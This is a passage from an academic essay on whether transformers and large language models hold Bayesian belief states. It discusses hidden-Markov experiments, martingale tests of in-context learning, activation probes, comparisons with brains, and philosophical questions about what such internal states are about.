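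The outputs shift correctly when the source changes. The implications for next-symbol prediction are less certain, because the paper describes the training target once as the next symbol and once as the posterior over hidden states. If the target was the posterior, the researchers trained the network to produce credences, and it is less surprising that it did.

A network can fit Bayesian predictions very closely and still rely on an unreliable mechanism. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a version with no attention in its top two layers, its error was still only 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols, but 1.79 bits at 50. Ruling out memorisation does not establish Bayesian inference either. In another of their tasks, the network had to learn a secret pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, out of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings. The correct prediction for a new input spreads probability evenly over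 the outputs that have not yet appeared, and a network could follow this rule without assigning a credence to any pairing.

Mohammadpour and Franke's experiment includes a test closer to the transfer test, which asks whether people can combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. In one context for each network, they withheld from training every case in which the parent came after both children. Each network had still learned what each child showed on its own in that context, and how two children combine in other contexts. A Bayesian would combine this knowledge immediately. The networks' predictions shifted in the right direction but gave agreeing children too little weight, much as people in the coin-guessing task made only about half the adjustment that a Bayesian would.

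The researchers traced the networks' shortfall to several small misalignments between components, which made the change in scale that strengthens the effect of two children only 67% as large in the withheld context as in the others. Nobody can yet explain the human result in this way.

### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Large language models can pick up a task from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Xie and colleagues (2021) and several later groups have argued that this approximates Bayesian inference. On this account, the model has an implicit prior over the hidden variables that might lie behind a text, and the examples in the prompt favour some over others. With θ for a hidden variable, its prediction is

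P(next | examples) = Σ P(next | θ) × P(θ | examples)

where the sum covers all values of θ.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of this account called the martingale property. When the order of the data carries no information, as with tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, imagining more data from her own predictions does not change a Bayesian's predictions on average. Suppose she starts with a uniform prior over the bias and sees seven heads in ten tosses. Her probability of heads on the next toss is 8/12, or 0.667. If she imagines that toss, her probability of heads on the following one is 9/13 after heads and 8/13 after tails. Weighted by her probabilities for the two imagined results, these average 0.667 again.

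A language model can also generate imaginary data and add them to its own prompt. A Bayesian's average prediction would stay the same, because imaginary data teach it nothing new. If a model first gave heads a probability of 2/3, then 0.75 after an imaginary head and 0.65 after an imaginary tail, its average prediction would rise to 0.717. Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple synthetic data. The average prediction held steady over short runs of generated data, but in some settings it drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also failed to shrink as a Bayesian's would when they saw more examples. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

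The conclusion depends on which sources the model's prior allows. An ideal Bayesian observer of the program with two states would fail the same test. After seeing a 0, she gives a probability of 0.641 that the next symbol is 0, but 0.623 that the one after it is. Her uncertainty never disappears either, since no number of 0s would take her credence in A for the next step above 0.851. Falck and colleagues limit their hypothesis to data whose order carries no information. But a model trained on human writing, where order nearly always matters, may reasonably give some credence to the possibility that the source changes.

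Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) report behaviour in *The Shape of Beliefs* that fits this explanation, though in a later model. They gave Llama 3.2 1,000 numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 300, followed by numbers from one with a mean of 700. The centre of the model's predictions moved quickly to 700, while their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. Someone who thought all the numbers came from one fixed distribution would still expect an average of about 336 after seeing 100 of the new ones.

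The martingale tests therefore rule out one natural Bayesian account but not all of them. This helps the Bayesian only a little, because if theorists can explain each failure by giving the model a different prior, they have the same freedom that Jones and Love criticised in psychology. Evidence from inside the model then becomes more important.

Sarfati and colleagues found that the activations for different means lie along a curve. When they moved an activation in a straight line from 300 towards 700, the predictions at the halfway point centred on 500 but were spread much more widely than before. Moving along the curve kept the spread closer to its original value of 100. They regard the extra spread as a distortion, but a Bayesian who thought means of 300 and 700 equally likely would also make widely spread predictions, with a standard deviation of about 224. Which result is correct depends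 on whether the researcher wanted to produce confidence in a mean of 500 or uncertainty between 300 and 700.

The evidence is even weaker for hidden variables in ordinary language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search of a large language model for groups of features arranged like the belief triangle or its equivalents with more corners. The model's predictions and the effects of interventions both supported this interpretation for only one group. It is not yet known whether similar structures exist for variables such as a word's grammatical role.

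### Brains and networks

In most ways, the evidence from small transformers is stronger than the evidence from brains. Researchers know the source's probabilities, so they can calculate the correct posterior without guessing what an animal has learned. They can also change the state they have found, which nobody did in the experiment on the monkeys' visual cortex.

The monkey experiment had one advantage, which was that the researchers could use random fluctuations in the cortex as a test. A trained transformer normally produces the same activations for the same input. The nearest substitute would be to check whether errors in the belief state correlate with errors in the output. If a probe reads 0.75 when the correct credence in A is 0.682, the network should also give a 0 slightly too high a probability, about 0.675 instead of 0.641. A probe that reads directions the network doesn't use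 should fail this test.

The ordinary probe's failure is also a warning for neuroscience. Emneby and colleagues cite Haufe and colleagues, who showed in 2014 that a decoder for brain scans can put a large weight on a channel that carries no signal. Researchers working from scans cannot test those weights by intervening.

The transformers matter to the debate about people mainly because they show that training on prediction alone can give a system internal states that closely match Bayesian credences, without anyone designing it to have them. This weakens the suspicion that it is always simpler to suppose a system merely behaves as if it were Bayesian. But in these networks such states can arise through sums, nonlinear corrections and rescaling that look little like Bayes' theorem, and brains may use other shortcuts.

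### What is a belief about a hidden state about?

The belief states in these networks meet some of the conditions for representation. They carry information, the network's predictions depend on them in at least some cases, and they can be inaccurate. For example, state B emits a 0 in 30% of cases, and a network that then raises its credence in A to 0.727 moves further from the truth, even though it has responded correctly to its evidence. Because the researcher knows both the hidden state and the correct posterior, she can tell whether an inaccurate belief comes from misleading evidence or from a mistake in the network's calculation. This is rarely possible with an ordinary language model.

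It is harder to say that the credence is about state A. As Shai and colleagues point out, infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same stream of symbols. Someone could replace A with two states that behave identically, or swap the names of A and B, without changing the training data. All these versions give the same probabilities for future symbols. Egan could therefore say that "credence in A" is the researcher's gloss on a state that only summarises what is likely to come next.

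Mohammadpour and Franke accept a similar limit. In their program, the parent's value determines the probabilities of the children's values. But the same patterns could arise if one child influenced the parent and the parent influenced the other child. The networks cannot learn from the symbols which structure produced them, so their internal state may be about the parent's value but cannot be about the parent as a common cause. The parent also appears as a symbol in the data, so the network has to predict even its value.

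A network that had to handle several sources would give a representationalist more evidence. Suppose a new rule made state A emit 0 with probability 0.4. A credence of 0.682 in A should stay the same, while the probability of a 0 should fall from 0.641 to 0.368. If the network's internal state also stayed the same and only its use of that state changed, "credence in A" would describe the state better than "expectation of a 0".

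Action could help in a similar way. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory of belief states to agents that act on their surroundings as well as observe them, so the belief state depends on both what they have seen and what they have done. An agent has more reason to keep track of the source's state if its success depends on that state and not just on predicting the next symbol.

Even then, the symbols alone would not determine what the source is. Suppose that A and B were a dry road and a wet one instead of states of a program, and that a faulty sensor produced the 0s and 1s. If the probabilities were the same, training could produce exactly the same network. Bayes' theorem would give the same credences in both cases, but on theories that ground content in history, the network's state would be about the road in one case and about a variable in a computer in the other.
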